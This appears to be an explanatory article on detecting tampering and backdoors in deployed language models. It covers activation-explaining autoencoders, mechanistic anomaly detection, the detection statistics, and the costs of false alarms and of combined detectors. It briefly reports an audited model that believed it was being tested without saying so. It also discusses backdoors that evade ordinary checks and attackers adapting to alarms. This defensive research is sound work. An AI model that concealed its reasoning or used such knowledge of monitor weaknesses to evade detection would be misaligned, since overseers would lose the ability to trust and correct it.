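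*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. If an alarm signaled only that something was wrong, a tool like this could suggest what was unusual about the activations that set it off.

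### Comparing a model with its normal behaviour

A probe for tampering needs examples of tampering, and may miss kinds that weren't among them. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour, because it flags cases where a model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted data. It doesn't identify what the difference means, so its signal is also content-free, but the signal doesn't depend on the model's own reports. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, set out the idea in 2022.

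An early version appeared in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The researchers turned each example into a list of numbers by combining the outputs of probes at every layer. They then measured how far a new example was from the trusted ones:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list for the new example, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the lists for trusted examples. A change counts for more in a direction that varies little among trusted examples, as in Rivera and Africa's test for a known vector, but this formula doesn't require guessing what the disturbance looks like.

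Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained names from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two behaviours apart on harder questions with new names.

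No detector worked well for all models and tasks. On addition, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.86 with Mistral 7B and 0.93 with Llama 3.1 8B. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, they averaged 0.49 and 0.53, about what guessing would give, although both models had learned the faulty rule. In an earlier version, every faulty answer went with the name Bob. Using many names made detection harder on most tasks, so the detectors had probably relied partly on the name instead of on how the model reached its answer.

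Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results with a different approach. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. For a new input, the score is

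score = average over trusted examples of corr(L_trusted, L_new)

where L_trusted and L_new are the losses on a trusted example and on the model's own output for the new input. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain how the model produced that output.

A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it probably depends on weights that can change without much effect on those answers, and it should therefore get a low score. The method achieved AUROCs of 0.98 or more for several kinds of backdoor in language models. An altered model has no record of how it used to behave. The method partly solves this problem without the original weights or the training data by using trusted examples as the comparison, as long as the model behaves normally on them.

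Even so, an AUROC of 0.98 wouldn't be enough for half of the alarms in the example to be true. Keenan and colleagues' method also runs each new input through many slightly different copies of the model, which would take a lot of computation for every conversation. It may be more useful as a second check on conversations flagged by an alarm that needs less computation. Attackers may also adapt to any alarm, so results on fixed tests can overstate how well it would work.

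### What should happen when it goes off?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but that researchers still know little about how well many of the techniques work. Some responses that don't depend on knowing the cause take far more resources than others.

The table shows the resources needed to handle 73,000 false alarms in four different ways. The estimates assume conversations of 1,000 tokens, two bytes per saved number and five minutes per review.

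| Response | Cost of the false alarms |
|---|---|
| Save the activations from every layer of Gemma 3 27B | About 49 terabytes of storage |
| Rerun the conversation on a clean copy of the model | About 7% more computing |
| Ask a person to review it | About 6,100 hours of work |
| Stop the conversation | 73,000 interrupted conversations |

Logging can take little storage if the operator is selective, since saving activations from one layer would take less than a terabyte. Human review would take about 95 hours for each real case and would expose many private conversations to a stranger. Reviewers might also stop taking the alarms seriously after seeing more than a thousand harmless cases for every real one. Stopping the conversation could do much more harm if the model is an agent halfway through a repair or a payment.

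A simple rule is to respond if

B / C > (1 − π)f / (πh)

where B is the benefit of responding to a real case and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm. The right-hand side is about 1,140 in the example. Logging could easily meet this standard, but automatic shutdown would do so only if the possible harm were very large or interruptions cost very little.

The alarm is most useful for choosing which conversations to check against a clean copy of the model. Checking only the 7.3% that set off the alarm would cover about 64 of the 100 cases with tampering, compared with about 7 if the same number were chosen at random. If a reliable check, such as comparing the weights with a trusted copy, takes little enough compute to run every time, the operator doesn't need the alarm to decide when to run it.

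The other 36 tampered conversations would be among about 927,000 that didn't set off the alarm. An operator who stopped checking those would miss more than a third of the tampering.

### When two alarms are better than one

A second detector can remove many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of the tampering that the first one catches and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. If the two detectors make unrelated errors, requiring both to go off leaves 57 true alarms and about 730 false ones. About 1 alarm in 14 is then real, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 with the first detector alone.

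If the same harmless conversations set off both detectors, the improvement is much smaller. The chance that both give a false alarm is

P(both) = f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)]

where f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the number of false alarms from 730 to about 3,300. Rare errors make the result very sensitive to ρ, so an operator has to measure how often the detectors fail together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

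The EleutherAI experiments suggest that detectors that seem different can perform similarly. When Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' performance across tasks and layers, two methods that measured activations in different ways had a correlation of 0.97, and another pair had a correlation of 0.99. Detectors that estimated how much parts of the model affected its answer were less similar to these, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types didn't improve performance. These correlations show that detectors succeed on the same tasks, but the calculation above depends on whether they make the same mistakes on individual conversations, which the correlations don't measure.

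Asking a model whether something is wrong and probing its activations could easily produce the same errors, because a strange but harmless request may affect both the answer and the activations. Comparing the activations with those from a clean copy of the model is a better second check, since both copies process the same text and its strangeness alone shouldn't make their activations differ. Detecting edited replies would still require a separate check against saved copies.
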